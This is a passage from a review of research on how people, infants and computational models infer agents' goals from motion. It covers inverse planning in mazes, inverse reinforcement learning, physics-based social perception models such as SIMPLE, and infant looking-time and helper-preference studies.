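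Baker and colleagues compared the three models with a simple heuristic, H, which looks only at the agent's last move and takes the goal to be whatever the agent just moved towards. Other researchers had proposed rules of this kind to explain how people recognise intentional or animate motion. H is the closest thing in the study to the cue-detection view. In the example, it agrees with the others that A has a probability of 0.98 when the agent goes round the wall. One step later it has forgotten the wall entirely:

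| Model | Probability of A after going round | Probability of A after the next step |
|---|---|---|
| M1, fixed goal | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| M2, γ = 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| H, last move only | 0.98 | 0.10 |

H is a special case of M2 in which γ is 1, so the agent picks a new goal after every action. When an agent takes a single shortest path to a fixed goal, H's predictions are usually close to those of the full models. The first experiment distinguished H from the full models mainly by using paths whose latest moves fitted two goals equally well but whose earlier moves favoured one of them.

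H still scores the last move by the Q values, which take the walls into account, so it is more like a planner with no memory than a detector of headings. If people's judgements fit M2 better than H, this is evidence that they combine information from the whole path. It is weaker evidence against their using a cue that measures direction and ignores walls.

### Where the method came from

Computer scientists had already posed a similar problem for other reasons. In 1998, Stuart Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning as the task of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that maximises reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the full set of reward functions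 for which a given way of acting is optimal, and gave three algorithms for choosing among them, since behaviour alone does not determine which one the agent is optimising.

One use for the method was teaching machines by example. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that it may be hard to write down exactly how a good driver trades off competing considerations. Their algorithm instead learned from an expert's demonstrations, on the assumption that the expert was maximising some weighted sum of known features.

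Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search for one reward function with a probability distribution over all possible reward functions. They assumed that the expert is more likely to choose an action the higher its Q value, using an exponential formula of the same form as the softmax rule. Their parameter α corresponds to β and represents the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They proved that, when the expert's behaviour is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the same answer as picking the most probable reward function under one particular prior. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived another probabilistic version of inverse reinforcement learning from the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the distribution that fits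 the evidence while assuming as little else as possible.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most algorithms still assume that the agent is optimal, follows the softmax rule, or follows a closely related rule based on maximum entropy.

Inverse planning lets the observer consider a narrower range of motives than most of this work does. A general reward function can assign any value to any square, whereas a goal in Baker's models is a place to reach, perhaps by way of another place. Baker and colleagues argued in 2006 that people attribute goals with this sort of structure, and that conventional inverse reinforcement learning leaves rewards far less constrained. Restricting goals in this way makes it possible to infer them from a few steps, but the model cannot infer a motive outside its list, such as wanting to avoid something,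 unless someone adds it.

### Layouts that nobody has seen before

The best argument for inverse planning is that one principle covers paths and layouts the observer has never seen. Ten places where a wall may or may not stand give 1,024 different mazes. An observer who had learned which movements go with which goals would need experience of many of these mazes, while an observer who can plan needs only to look at a new one and work out what an agent would do there.

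The model can also predict behaviour in a new maze. The observer works out how likely an action is under each goal, then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of that goal. Consider again the agent that went round the wall, which the observer now thinks has a 0.98 probability of heading for A. The next day its goal is the same, but someone has rebuilt the maze so that the remaining cost to A is 7 through the gap and 9 going round. The remaining costs to B are still 6 through the gap and 10 going round. At β = 1, the model predicts that the agent will go through the gap with a probability of 0.88, although nobody has seen it do so. An observer who had only learned that this agent goes round walls would predict the opposite.

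Baker and colleagues note that some earlier computer programs for recognising plans needed a person to supply the probability of each action under each goal, while others had to estimate it from a large set of recorded behaviour. A model of planning generates these probabilities itself. Ramachandran and Amir similarly argue for learning an expert's rewards instead of copying the expert's movements, because a machine that has learned the rewards can compute new behaviour when its environment changes.

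The principle also extends to the chases that are difficult for cue detection. If the state includes the prey's position and the pursuer is rewarded for catching it, running straight at the prey has the highest value in some positions, and cutting off its escape does in others.

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applies the same reversal to social goals, using a model in which one agent's reward can depend on another's. An agent that gains when the other gains will tend to help it, and an agent that loses when the other gains will tend to hinder it. The observer infers the sign and size of this dependence along with each agent's own goal. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent knows the whole layout, so the observer has to infer what the agent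 has seen and believes as well as what it wants.

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the model to design animations. Its program searches for animations that would lead an inverse planner to a chosen conclusion, for example that a robot is helping another character. A helpful robot that follows its own best plan may do nothing because the other character needs no help, so viewers can't see that it is helpful. In one of the paper's studies, viewers were nine times as likely to recognise the relationship between two characters in the program's animations as in animations made by ordinary planning. The model therefore predicts people's impressions well enough to help design animations, whether or not people form those impressions by the same calculation.

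This generality depends on the model's assumptions. In the 2009 experiments, participants learned from the instructions that they were watching intelligent aliens, and in two of the three experiments the possible goals were marked on the screen. The costs and effects of each move were built into the model. Baker and colleagues think it plausible that people bring equivalent knowledge with them, but they say researchers should test this.

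The equations also don't specify how an observer would reverse a plan. People might have a theory of how agents plan, or they might use their own ability to plan, imagining what they would do in the agent's place with each goal in turn. If they use their own planning, someone who plans routes in an unusual way should also misread other people's routes in a corresponding way. Baker and colleagues propose a test along these lines, in which researchers would measure how observers plan their own movements to predict how they interpret someone else's.

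## Do people reverse a plan or recognise a pattern?

When a dot heads straight for the only door in a room, an observer who reverses a plan will conclude that it wants to reach the door, and so will one who assumes that things want whatever they are moving towards. Inverse planning could therefore predict people's judgements well even if people don't make them that way. To tell the two apart, experimenters need displays for which inverse planning and a simpler rule predict different judgements.

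In most of these experiments, people watch an animation and judge what the shapes are trying to do, and researchers correlate the average answers with each model's probabilities. A correlation (r) of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Researchers usually compare inverse planning with a model based on motion cues or, in more recent work, a neural network trained on examples.

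### Judging goals in a maze

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments with their mazes. In the first, 16 participants watched a dot that left a trail behind it, and the animation stopped before the dot reached a goal. They picked the most likely of the three marked goals and rated the other two against it, on a scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". The 99 animations varied the position of goal C, the dot's route, whether the wall had a gap, and how much of the route participants saw before answering.

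Participants took account of routes that the dot could have taken but didn't. When the wall was solid, they thought a dot going round it was about as likely to be heading for A as for B. When the wall had a gap that the dot didn't use, they thought B less likely. The dot made the same movements in both cases, so a rule based only on movements can't explain the difference.

The table gives the correlations for all three experiments. Baker and colleagues calculated them with a form of cross-validation, which guards against favouring a model just because it has more parameters to adjust.

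| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the correlation with people's judgments was only 0.01 higher for M2, the best model, than for H, a rule that uses only the dot's last move. The difference was statistically significant, but it was small because the last move usually pointed to the same goal as the rest of the path. All four models made similar predictions for most of the animations, and the overall correlation mainly reflects these easy cases.

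The models' predictions diverged at the tenth and eleventh steps in the mazes with a gap. At the tenth step, the dot's latest moves always fitted A and B equally well. If the dot had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas H predicted about equal ratings. In some animations, the dot then stepped clearly towards B at the eleventh step. Participants switched to B, as M2 and H predicted, but M1 still predicted a higher rating for A, and M3 predicted only a weak shift. Only M2 matched participants' judgements both when the earlier route mattered and when a new move outweighed it. All of H's outliers, and most of M1's and M3's, came from these animations.

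These cases are better evidence than the overall correlations, and they show that people combine information from different parts of a path. They don't rule out every cue-based explanation, because an observer could also add up cues over time.

In the second experiment, another 16 participants saw a longer path and then judged which goal the dot "had in mind" at an earlier point on it. Their answers changed along the path. M1 and M3 did badly because they assume a single final goal for the whole path, so their prediction is the same at every point.

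M2 fitted these answers best with a β of 0.5 and a γ of 0.65, compared with 2 and 0.25 in the first experiment. Participants therefore seemed to expect a more erratic agent that changed its goal more often. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they said scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. Asking about the goal at different points may also have suggested that it changed.

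In the third experiment, 23 participants predicted what an agent would do next. They watched it travel to a marked goal, then rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. One route was direct, and the other passed through a place that might be a subgoal. They made this judgement four times in each condition, seeing one more example path each time.

People came to expect the indirect route when the agent repeatedly made an unnecessary detour through the same place, but not when a wall explained the bend in the path. The effect was stronger when the detours were longer or began from different starting places. M3 predicted all of this. M1 always predicted the direct route, while M2 and H treated each detour as a change of goal and so predicted more changes at random. H had a more basic problem too, because the agent hadn't yet moved from the new starting place. Baker and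 colleagues had to extend both H and M2 before either could make a prediction.

M2 fitted participants' ratings best in the first two experiments and M3 in the third, which raises the worry that inverse planning can fit anything if researchers choose the model afterwards. Baker and colleagues answered this by calculating how well each model explained the agents' paths, without using the ratings. In each experiment, the model that best fitted the ratings also best explained the paths. An observer who adopted whichever kind of goal best explained the behaviour would therefore have made the same choices that participants seem to have made.

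This agreement holds only for the best model in each experiment. In the first, H explained the paths worst but predicted people's ratings second best. In the second, M3 explained the paths much better than H did but predicted the ratings much worse. So the calculation supports the idea that people choose the right kind of goal for the situation, but three matches are not strong evidence.

### The same movements among different walls

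In *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum showed twenty participants a red dot and a green dot taking a few steps in a maze. Participants judged whether each dot was approaching or avoiding the other, or answered that they couldn't tell. In three of the seven layouts, the dots took identical paths and only the positions of the gaps in the walls differed.

The cue-based models in this study treat a dot as approaching the other dot if it gets closer and avoiding it if it gets further away. One version allows for walls by measuring distance along the shortest open route, but neither version accounts for anything beyond the next step. In the planning models, a dot gains or loses reward according to its distance from the other dot over time. A dot whose goal is to get away may then have to move closer first, just as someone trapped in a corner might have to run past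 their pursuer to reach the only exit.

People's judgements depended on where the gaps were. When the dots moved towards each other, participants were unsure what the red dot was doing in one layout, but thought it was approaching when the gap was on the other side of the maze. They also thought it was approaching when it moved towards the green dot instead of using an exit behind it. Without that exit, they were unsure again. The planning model predicted these changes, while the cue-based model made the same prediction for a given pattern of movement whatever the layout.

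Someone who thinks people recognise goals from motion cues could add a rule that passing up an exit is a sign that a dot is approaching, but the rule works only because a dot trying to escape would have used the exit.

The study could not settle how much planning people attribute to each dot. It tested one planning model in which each dot expects the other to wander at random, and another in which each dot expects the other to plan towards a goal. Both models accounted for people's judgements, so people may see one dot as avoiding another without assuming that the first has any idea what the second wants.

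### Wanting something that isn't there

The agents in the studies above could see everything in the maze, but those in the 2017 study by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues could not see all of their surroundings. Its animations showed a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks, one hidden behind a building. He might see a Korean truck in the nearer spot, walk past it and round the building, find a Lebanese truck, then turn back and go to the Korean one.

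Observers can infer that he would have preferred a third truck, the Mexican one, and had thought it might be behind the building. He never moves towards a Mexican truck because there isn't one, so a rule based on what he approaches could not produce this inference. A planning model in which he knew where all the trucks were would also fail, because it could account for his walk round the building only as a mistake.

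The model instead tests combinations of beliefs and desires. The walk is likely if he strongly preferred Mexican food to Korean and thought the Mexican truck might be there, but neither the preference nor the belief explains it alone. The full model predicted people's ratings better than versions that ignored the effort of walking or assumed that he knew where the trucks were.

### Helping and hindering

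Social goals are hard to detect from cues because the same goal can lead to very different movements. Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults a maze containing a flower, a tree and two agents, one large and one small. The large agent could push the small one and, in half of the 24 scenarios, a boulder. It could help the small agent by pushing it towards its goal, moving the boulder out of its path, or getting out of the way.

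The model uses one formula for both helpers and hinderers. The large agent's reward is the reward it expects the small agent to get, multiplied by a positive number for a helper or a negative one for a hinderer, minus a penalty for its own moves.

The rival model used ten cues, including how far the large agent had just moved, how far it was from each object, and whether it was getting closer to the small agent. Ullman and colleagues weighted the cues by fitting the model to the participants' own answers. Overall, the inverse planning model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with people's judgements and the cue model's had 0.77, but the models had different strengths.

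| Judgement about the large agent | Inverse planning | Ten cues |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| It wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| It is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| It is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue-based model predicted judgements about simple goals slightly better than inverse planning did, but it could not reliably distinguish helping from hindering. It often gave the two about equal probability when people were confident of one. It also transferred badly between scenarios. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to the scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation with people's judgements fell to 0.42. When they swapped the two sets, the correlation was 0.36.

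The set of cues could have been stronger. It included the small agent's distance from each object but not whether that distance was shrinking, which is an obvious sign that someone is helping it. Adding this cue might have closed much of the gap in scenarios where the large agent pushes the small one. Moving a boulder is harder to capture with a simple cue, because it helps by shortening the small agent's route, possibly before the small agent has moved. To detect that, an observer would have to work out the route, which is part of planning.

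People's judgements also differed from the planner's in a way that suggests they use cues. In one scenario, the small agent was already close to the flower when the large one pushed it a step nearer and then went off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, but the planner did not, because the small agent hardly needed help and the large one could have avoided the effort. A simple rule that pushing someone towards their goal is helping would match people's judgements better here. By the end of the full videos, however, people and the planner rated the same goal as most likely in 23 of the 24 scenarios.

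### Shapes that push and collide

The mazes leave out most of the physics of the 1944 film, in which shapes strike each other and force doors. In *Adventures in Flatland*, Shu, Kryven and colleagues (2020) restored the physics with 10-second animations in which two circular agents of different strengths could push each other and carry an object. They asked 120 people what the agents' goals were, how the agents were related and which was stronger.

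Their model tests different combinations of goals, relationships and strengths. For each combination, it plans what the agents would do and uses a physics engine to predict the resulting motion. The closer the prediction is to the observed motion, the more probable the combination. The model's results correlated with people's judgements at 0.84 for goals, 0.90 for relationships and 0.75 for the difference in strength. The model outperformed three others trained on the motion cues in 400 other animations, including a neural network that processed the cues in sequence and could find its own patterns in them.

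Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, used a larger set of 500 animations called PHASE, with 320 for training models, 80 for tuning them and 100 for testing. In each, two trapezoids move among walls, circular objects and four coloured landmarks. The trapezoids differ in size and strength and can see only part of the scene. There are 36 possible goals, such as getting the pink object to the red landmark or keeping the other trapezoid away from it. The trapezoids may collaborate, pursue unrelated goals or compete over the same object, or one may try to stop the other from reaching its goal.

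The shapes are programmed agents with assigned goals, so researchers can check whether viewers are right as well as whether they agree. Two hundred people judged the test videos, 20 per video. On average, they identified 78 per cent of the goals, compared with about 3 per cent for random guessing. They also identified 89 per cent of the relationships as friendly, neutral or adversarial, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. When Ying and colleagues repeatedly split the viewers into two halves, the halves' answers correlated on average at 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relationships.

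These results show that people can identify a programmed agent's goal from its motion. Viewers had to choose a goal from the list for every agent, so the results don't show whether people can tell if a shape has a goal at all.

Viewers also judged that the programmed agents behaved much as people would. Ying and colleagues had people control the shapes in some extra videos, then asked 186 viewers how likely a human was to behave like the agents they saw. The average rating was 4.06 out of 5 for the videos people made and 3.98 for matching PHASE videos.

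### Simulating and comparing

Ying and colleagues' own model, SIMPLE, works by repeatedly simulating the scene and comparing the result with what happened:

1. It proposes 15 hypotheses, each giving both agents' goals, their strengths and their attitudes to each other.
2. For each hypothesis, a planner chooses the agents' actions and a physics engine works out how everything would move.
3. It compares the simulated paths with the observed ones. The smaller the difference, the more probable the hypothesis.
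4. It picks a short stretch of the video, favouring places where the simulation went wrong, and uses the motion there to propose a replacement.
5. It keeps or rejects the replacement at random, with odds that favour hypotheses that fit the whole video, and then starts another round.

After six rounds, SIMPLE adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that share a goal. For example, hypotheses that give the red agent the same goal but different strengths all count towards that goal.

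Ying and colleagues compared SIMPLE with three other models. The first was a planner without physics, which records only facts such as whether an agent is touching an object or an object is on a landmark. The second was SocialGNN, a neural network that Manasi Malik and Leyla Isik designed to classify relationships. It represents each frame as a graph whose points are the agents and objects, with lines joining those in contact. Ying and colleagues extended it to infer goals as well and trained it on PHASE. The third was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, meaning one trained on both images and text. They gave it written instructions, the list of possible goals and the video.

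SIMPLE was the most accurate of the four models. Its correlations with people's answers were 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while those of the other three were below 0.6. Its accuracy on relationships did not differ significantly from people's in any kind of scenario, and its accuracy on goals differed significantly in only one kind.

When the agents had unrelated goals, the planner without physics was good at recognising that their relationship was neutral, because they were moving towards different things. But it identified only 35 per cent of their goals. Simulating forces helps here, because it is easier to tell whether an agent means to push a circle to a landmark if you know whether the agent is strong enough to move it.

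SocialGNN did worst with competing agents. Two agents pulling an object in different directions move together and stay attached to it, much like two agents carrying it. SocialGNN often classified them as collaborating and never identified their relationship correctly. SIMPLE got 91 per cent of these relationships right, because two agents with the same destination would be unlikely to move so irregularly.

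SIMPLE was less successful at identifying the competing agents' goals. It identified 59 per cent of them (95 per cent confidence interval 41 to 77), while people identified 76 per cent. In one video, the green agent steals a blue circle from the red agent to take it to a different landmark. SIMPLE identified the red agent's goal correctly but favoured the explanation that the green agent only wanted to keep the circle away from the red agent's landmark. Both goals can produce nearly the same motion while the agents struggle over the circle. Ying and colleagues suggest that the motion before contact often reveals the goal, and that a model needs to combine evidence over a longer period to use that earlier motion.

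### How fair were the comparisons?

SIMPLE's simulator works in the same way as the one that generated the videos, so its assumptions about how the agents plan and how objects move were almost exactly right. The Flatland model had the same advantage, but SIMPLE's learned rivals did not. The two models' high accuracy is therefore unsurprising. Their agreement with people's answers is more informative, because the viewers had no access to the simulator and still tended to reach the same conclusions.

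SocialGNN, however, had only 320 training videos, which contain 640 agents, or about 18 examples for each of the 36 goals. Viewers had only a short tutorial and a quiz, but they had spent their lives watching people carry, grab and fight over things. On the learned-patterns view, that experience is their training. SocialGNN's failure shows that a few hundred videos were not enough for this network, and a larger network with far more examples might do better.

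Gemini 2.5 Pro's difficulty with competing agents is also weak evidence about what current vision-language models can do. Ying and colleagues tested it with one prompt and default settings, and Google has since released several newer models. Even if a newer model matched people on every video, its answers alone would not show whether it had learned to recognise patterns or to do something closer to simulation.

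The comparison with people depends on what counts as human performance. The 78 per cent figure is the average for individual viewers. In the experiment with the extra videos, the viewers' most common answer was right for 97 per cent of the goals in the PHASE videos. A model that matches a typical viewer may therefore still be less accurate than the viewers' most common answer.

In these correlations, disagreement between people also counts as uncertainty. Each viewer of the PHASE test videos chose one goal per agent, so if 14 out of 20 chose the same goal, that goal scored 0.7. A score of 0.7 could mean every viewer was about 70 per cent sure of that goal, or that 14 were certain of it and six were certain of another. According to inverse planning, each observer weighs several possible goals. The participants in Baker and colleagues' first maze experiment rated all three goals, so their answers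 are more direct evidence of this.

### The cost of planning

People may not be able to do all of a planner's calculations, even if their answers match the planner's. The maze for the approaching and avoiding experiment was 23 by 23 squares, which gives 529 positions for one dot but about 280,000 combinations of positions for two. A movable boulder in the same maze would raise the total to about 148 million. Including beliefs adds more calculations, because an agent that can't see everything has to plan for every possible state of the hidden part.

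SIMPLE avoids checking every possibility but still needs a lot of computation. With 15 hypotheses and six rounds, it simulates each video about 90 times. At every step of a simulation, the planner tries 1,000 possible continuations for each of the two agents. Across all the simulations, that makes about 180,000 continuations for each moment of the video. Ying and colleagues accept that people probably don't perceive social events this way, given how quickly and easily they do it.

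They suggest that people may learn to guess the result of a slower process. A programmer could run a planner on many scenes, then train a neural network to predict the planner's answers directly from the motion. This is called amortised inference, because the work of the slow calculations is spread over all the network's later quick answers. A quick answer could also give the planner a starting point, so that it would need to test only a few likely goals.

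SIMPLE already works partly in this way. It uses motion cues, such as what each agent has reached or moved towards, to choose which goals to test. A small neural network trained on PHASE videos estimates how strong each agent is. SIMPLE therefore uses cues to generate explanations and simulations to test them, which combines elements of the views it was meant to help separate.

If people work this way too, we cannot tell from their judgements of familiar scenes whether they are planning or recognising a pattern, because a well-trained guess gives the same answer as the planner. The difference should appear in unfamiliar layouts where a cue suggests the wrong goal, such as one in which an agent has to run towards its pursuer to reach an exit behind it. People who have only a moment to answer should tend to say that the agent is approaching the pursuer, but should notice the exit and change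 their minds if given more time.

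## What infants and animals expect of moving agents

An observer who infers goals by inverse planning has to assume that agents act efficiently (the rationality principle). Adults could have learned this assumption from years of watching people and talking about what they want. If infants who can't yet talk also make it, it doesn't depend on language, and the younger the infants are, the less experience they could have learned it from. If other animals make it too, it probably isn't specific to humans.

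### Measuring expectations by looking time

Infants can't say what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look at events. In the violation-of-expectation method, an infant watches an agent behave consistently over several trials and then sees two new outcomes, one expected and one unexpected. The experimenter makes the expected outcome look less like the earlier trials. An infant who has understood the action should therefore look longer at the unexpected outcome, even though a preference for new sights should favor the expected one. In a related method, habituation, the experimenter repeats the first event until the infant loses interest.

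McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe the limits of such measures in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, drawing on ten years of work by ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiments in many laboratories. A longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and experimenters can rarely tell which. Many infant measures may also give inconsistent results when researchers test the same infant twice. A larger sample makes an average effect easier to detect but doesn't make the measurement of any one infant more reliable.

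### Detours and hidden barriers

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. They then took the barrier away. In one test the small circle went straight to the large one, and in the other it jumped as before. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen that movement. Infants in another group, who had first seen the same jumps with no barrier in the circle's way, did not look longer at the jump in the test.

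György Gergely and Gergely Csibra explain such results with what they call the teleological stance, in which the infant assumes that an action is an efficient way to reach a goal in the physical surroundings. Under this assumption, anyone who knows two of the three (action, goal and surroundings) can work out the third. The infants in the 1995 experiment knew the goal and the new surroundings, so they could work out which action to expect.

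Csibra, Bíró and colleagues tested the other two inferences in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (2003). In one experiment, infants saw a circle jump on its way to a goal while a screen hid the place where a barrier might be. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the screen came away and there was no barrier, so they seem to have inferred one from the jump. In the other experiment, twelve-month-olds inferred the goal of an action they had not seen completed. Nine-month-olds failed at both tasks.

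Liu and Spelke reported the basic expectation earlier, at six months, in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (2017). Their infants also expected an agent that had made pointless detours to move efficiently once a new obstacle appeared. This suggests that infants expect agents in general to move efficiently, and don't have to learn this about each one.

### Objects and places

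When a person repeatedly reaches for the toy on the left, the goal could be the toy or its location. In *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, Woodward (1998) distinguished these possibilities by swapping the toys after infants had become used to the reach. The hand then took a new path to the same toy or the old path to the other toy. Infants from five months looked longer at the reach for the other toy, although the pattern was weaker at five months than at nine. Infants who saw a rod touch the toy did not show this pattern.

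Infants also attribute goals to things other than human hands. Torabian and Grossman describe an experiment by Luo in which three-month-olds watched a self-propelled box repeatedly approach a cone. The infants showed more interest when the box then approached a newly introduced object.

Experience also plays some part. Sommerville and colleagues (2005) found that three-month-olds expected a person's reach to have a goal when the infants had direct experience of the task. But infants also have expectations about agents unlike themselves, such as boxes, and about actions they have never performed, such as jumping over a wall, so they cannot have learned about every agent this way.

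### What a goal is worth to an agent

An observer can identify an agent's goal without knowing how much the agent values it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, asked whether infants use an agent's effort to infer how much it values a goal. Their model gives an action the utility U = R − C, where R is the reward of reaching the goal and C is the cost of getting there.

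In the first experiment, infants watched an agent that could jump over barriers to reach either of two other characters, which the paper's diagrams show as a square and a triangle. The agent jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach the square, and jumped a medium barrier but refused a high one to reach the triangle. Suppose jumping the low, medium and high barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, and staying put has a utility of 0. The agent's choices then imply that it values the square at between 1 and 2 units and the triangle at between 2 and 3. If the agent later stands between them on level ground, where reaching either takes 0.5 units of effort, going to the triangle has a utility of 1.5 to 2.5 and going to the square only 0.5 to 1.5. An infant who reasons this way should be surprised if the agent goes to the square.

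The infants did look longer at that choice, and did so again in two further experiments that replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps.

| What varied the cost | Infants | Average look when the agent chose the square | Average look when it chose the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

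Liu and colleagues chose these displays to rule out simpler explanations. A jump over a higher barrier is also longer and faster, so the ramps kept distance and speed the same. But the agent climbed higher on a steeper ramp, so the third experiment used gaps in level ground. Infants first saw a ball fall into each gap and shatter. In all the experiments, the agent approached both characters equally often, so infants could not have relied on how often it approached each one.

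Infants could still reach this expectation without subtraction. The agent jumped the medium barrier for the triangle but refused to jump it for the square, so an infant who remembered only these two events would also expect the agent to prefer the triangle. Liu and colleagues compared their model with simpler ones, based on effort alone, reward alone or particular cues, and found that only the full model accounted for both these results and those of earlier infant studies. An experiment in which the agent never faces the same barrier for both characters would be a more direct check.

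Ten-month-olds cannot climb or jump like this, so they were not remembering how hard it is. But they have spent ten months lifting their arms against gravity and watching other people move. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the ability comes from such experience or guides infants from the beginning.

### Goals with or without minds

On the teleological reading, none of this requires infants to know that agents have minds. The small circle ends up at the large one, the barrier is in the way, and the jump is the shortest way past it, all of which are facts about the world outside the agent. The mentalistic reading adds the agent's desires, which determine the goal, and its beliefs, which replace the actual surroundings in the explanation. The planning models for the mazes and the food trucks differ in much the same way, since only the food-truck model includes beliefs.

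The jumping circle experiment cannot distinguish the two readings, because the circle should take the same path whether it sees the barrier or merely has one in front of it. Researchers therefore test cases in which an agent is wrong or ignorant. In an experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon that Torabian and Grossman describe, a person did not know that a toy had moved to another box. Fifteen-month-olds looked longer when she reached for the box that held the toy, as if they expected her to act on her false belief. Surian and colleagues found a similar result in 13-month-olds who watched an animated caterpillar look for food.

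Hamlin and colleagues found that 10-month-olds are sensitive to what agents know. In their puppet show, a lion showed which of two toys it preferred, and elephants later opened doors that let the lion reach one toy or the other. Infants favoured the elephant that let the lion reach its preferred toy, but only if the elephants had seen the lion show its preference.

Gergely and Csibra hold that infants reason about goals first and attribute mental states later. Saxe and colleagues count even the earlier goal reasoning as attributing mental states, so part of the dispute is about terminology. The evidence that infants expect efficient action at 6 to 12 months is compatible with either view. If the later findings hold up, infants begin to attribute mental states around their first birthday, after they have come to expect efficient movement.

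### Attention to motion cues

A sceptic could say that infants are responding to motion that catches the eye, and newborns do respond to such motion. They are sensitive to objects that start moving by themselves. In *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*, Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2021) found that newborns looked longer at an object that suddenly sped up and then slowed down than at one moving at a constant speed. A single change of speed had no such effect, and neither did slowing down and then speeding up. Newly hatched chicks that have seen no other animals also prefer self-propelled shapes to ones that move only because something has hit them, according to work that Abdai, Baño Terencio and Miklósi (2017) review in *Novel approach to study the perception of animacy in dogs*.

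These preferences show that sensitivity to some animacy cues needs very little experience, but not that newborns or chicks expect anything of the object, let alone an efficient route. *I like the way you move* (2024) describes two explanations of how the cues lead to an understanding of agents. Infants may be born with a mechanism specifically for animate things, or they may start with general preferences that direct their attention to animals and people, and learn the rest by watching them.

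Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Infants' perception of chasing*, tested which cues in a chase attract infants. They showed 192 infants aged 4 and 10 months pairs of displays side by side. Infants strongly preferred a chase to discs that moved like billiard balls. The chase combined acceleration, sharp turning and attraction of one disc to another, so the researchers also compared each cue separately with the billiard-ball display. Acceleration drew nearly as much attention as the whole chase, attraction drew a little, and turning drew none. The separate effects added up to at least the effect of the chase, so infants gave the chase no extra attention beyond what its cues drew separately.

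Other experiments found the opposite preference. *Perception of animate motion in dogs* describes studies in which five-month-olds, adults and dogs soon turned away from a chase to look at shapes moving independently. The proposed explanation is that they recognised the chase quickly and then lost interest. But unpredictable motion may be attractive in itself. *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion* reports that even inexperienced chicks prefer it. Looking times alone are weak evidence that infants recognise chases if researchers can interpret both longer and shorter looking as recognition.

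The experiments on efficiency are harder to explain in this way. If infants looked longer at a jump only because it is more eye-catching than a straight path, those who had earlier seen pointless jumps should also have looked longer at it, but they did not. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the agent crossed the same level ground whichever character it chose, so the infants' preference must have come from what they had seen earlier.

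### Helpers and hinderers

The evidence that infants understand helping is more open to doubt. In a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, a puppet tried and failed to climb a hill. A helper bumped it up, and a hinderer bumped it down. Most infants of 6 and 10 months then reached for the helper, which suggested that they had understood the climber's goal and judged the others by it.

In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf and colleagues (2012) noticed that the climber also bounced when it reached the top. They presented evidence that infants chose whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* with experiments that compared the effects of bouncing and the direction of the climber's gaze, and concluded that infants preferred helpers when the climber looked towards its goal.

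Later attempts to repeat the original result raised doubt about whether infants prefer helpers at all. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) received detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. In the fourth ManyBabies project, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analysed data from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the social condition, 49.3 per cent chose the helper. When the characters pushed an inanimate object instead, 55.9 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

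*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports a preference for helpers in a different scene, involving a ball, and measured by looking instead of reaching. The preference may therefore depend on the scene or the measure, but the hill experiment is no longer good evidence for it. A preference for helpers is also different from understanding helping, since an infant could recognise that one puppet was helping another, as adults do with shapes in a maze, and still have no preference about which puppet to reach for.

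### Dogs and moving robots

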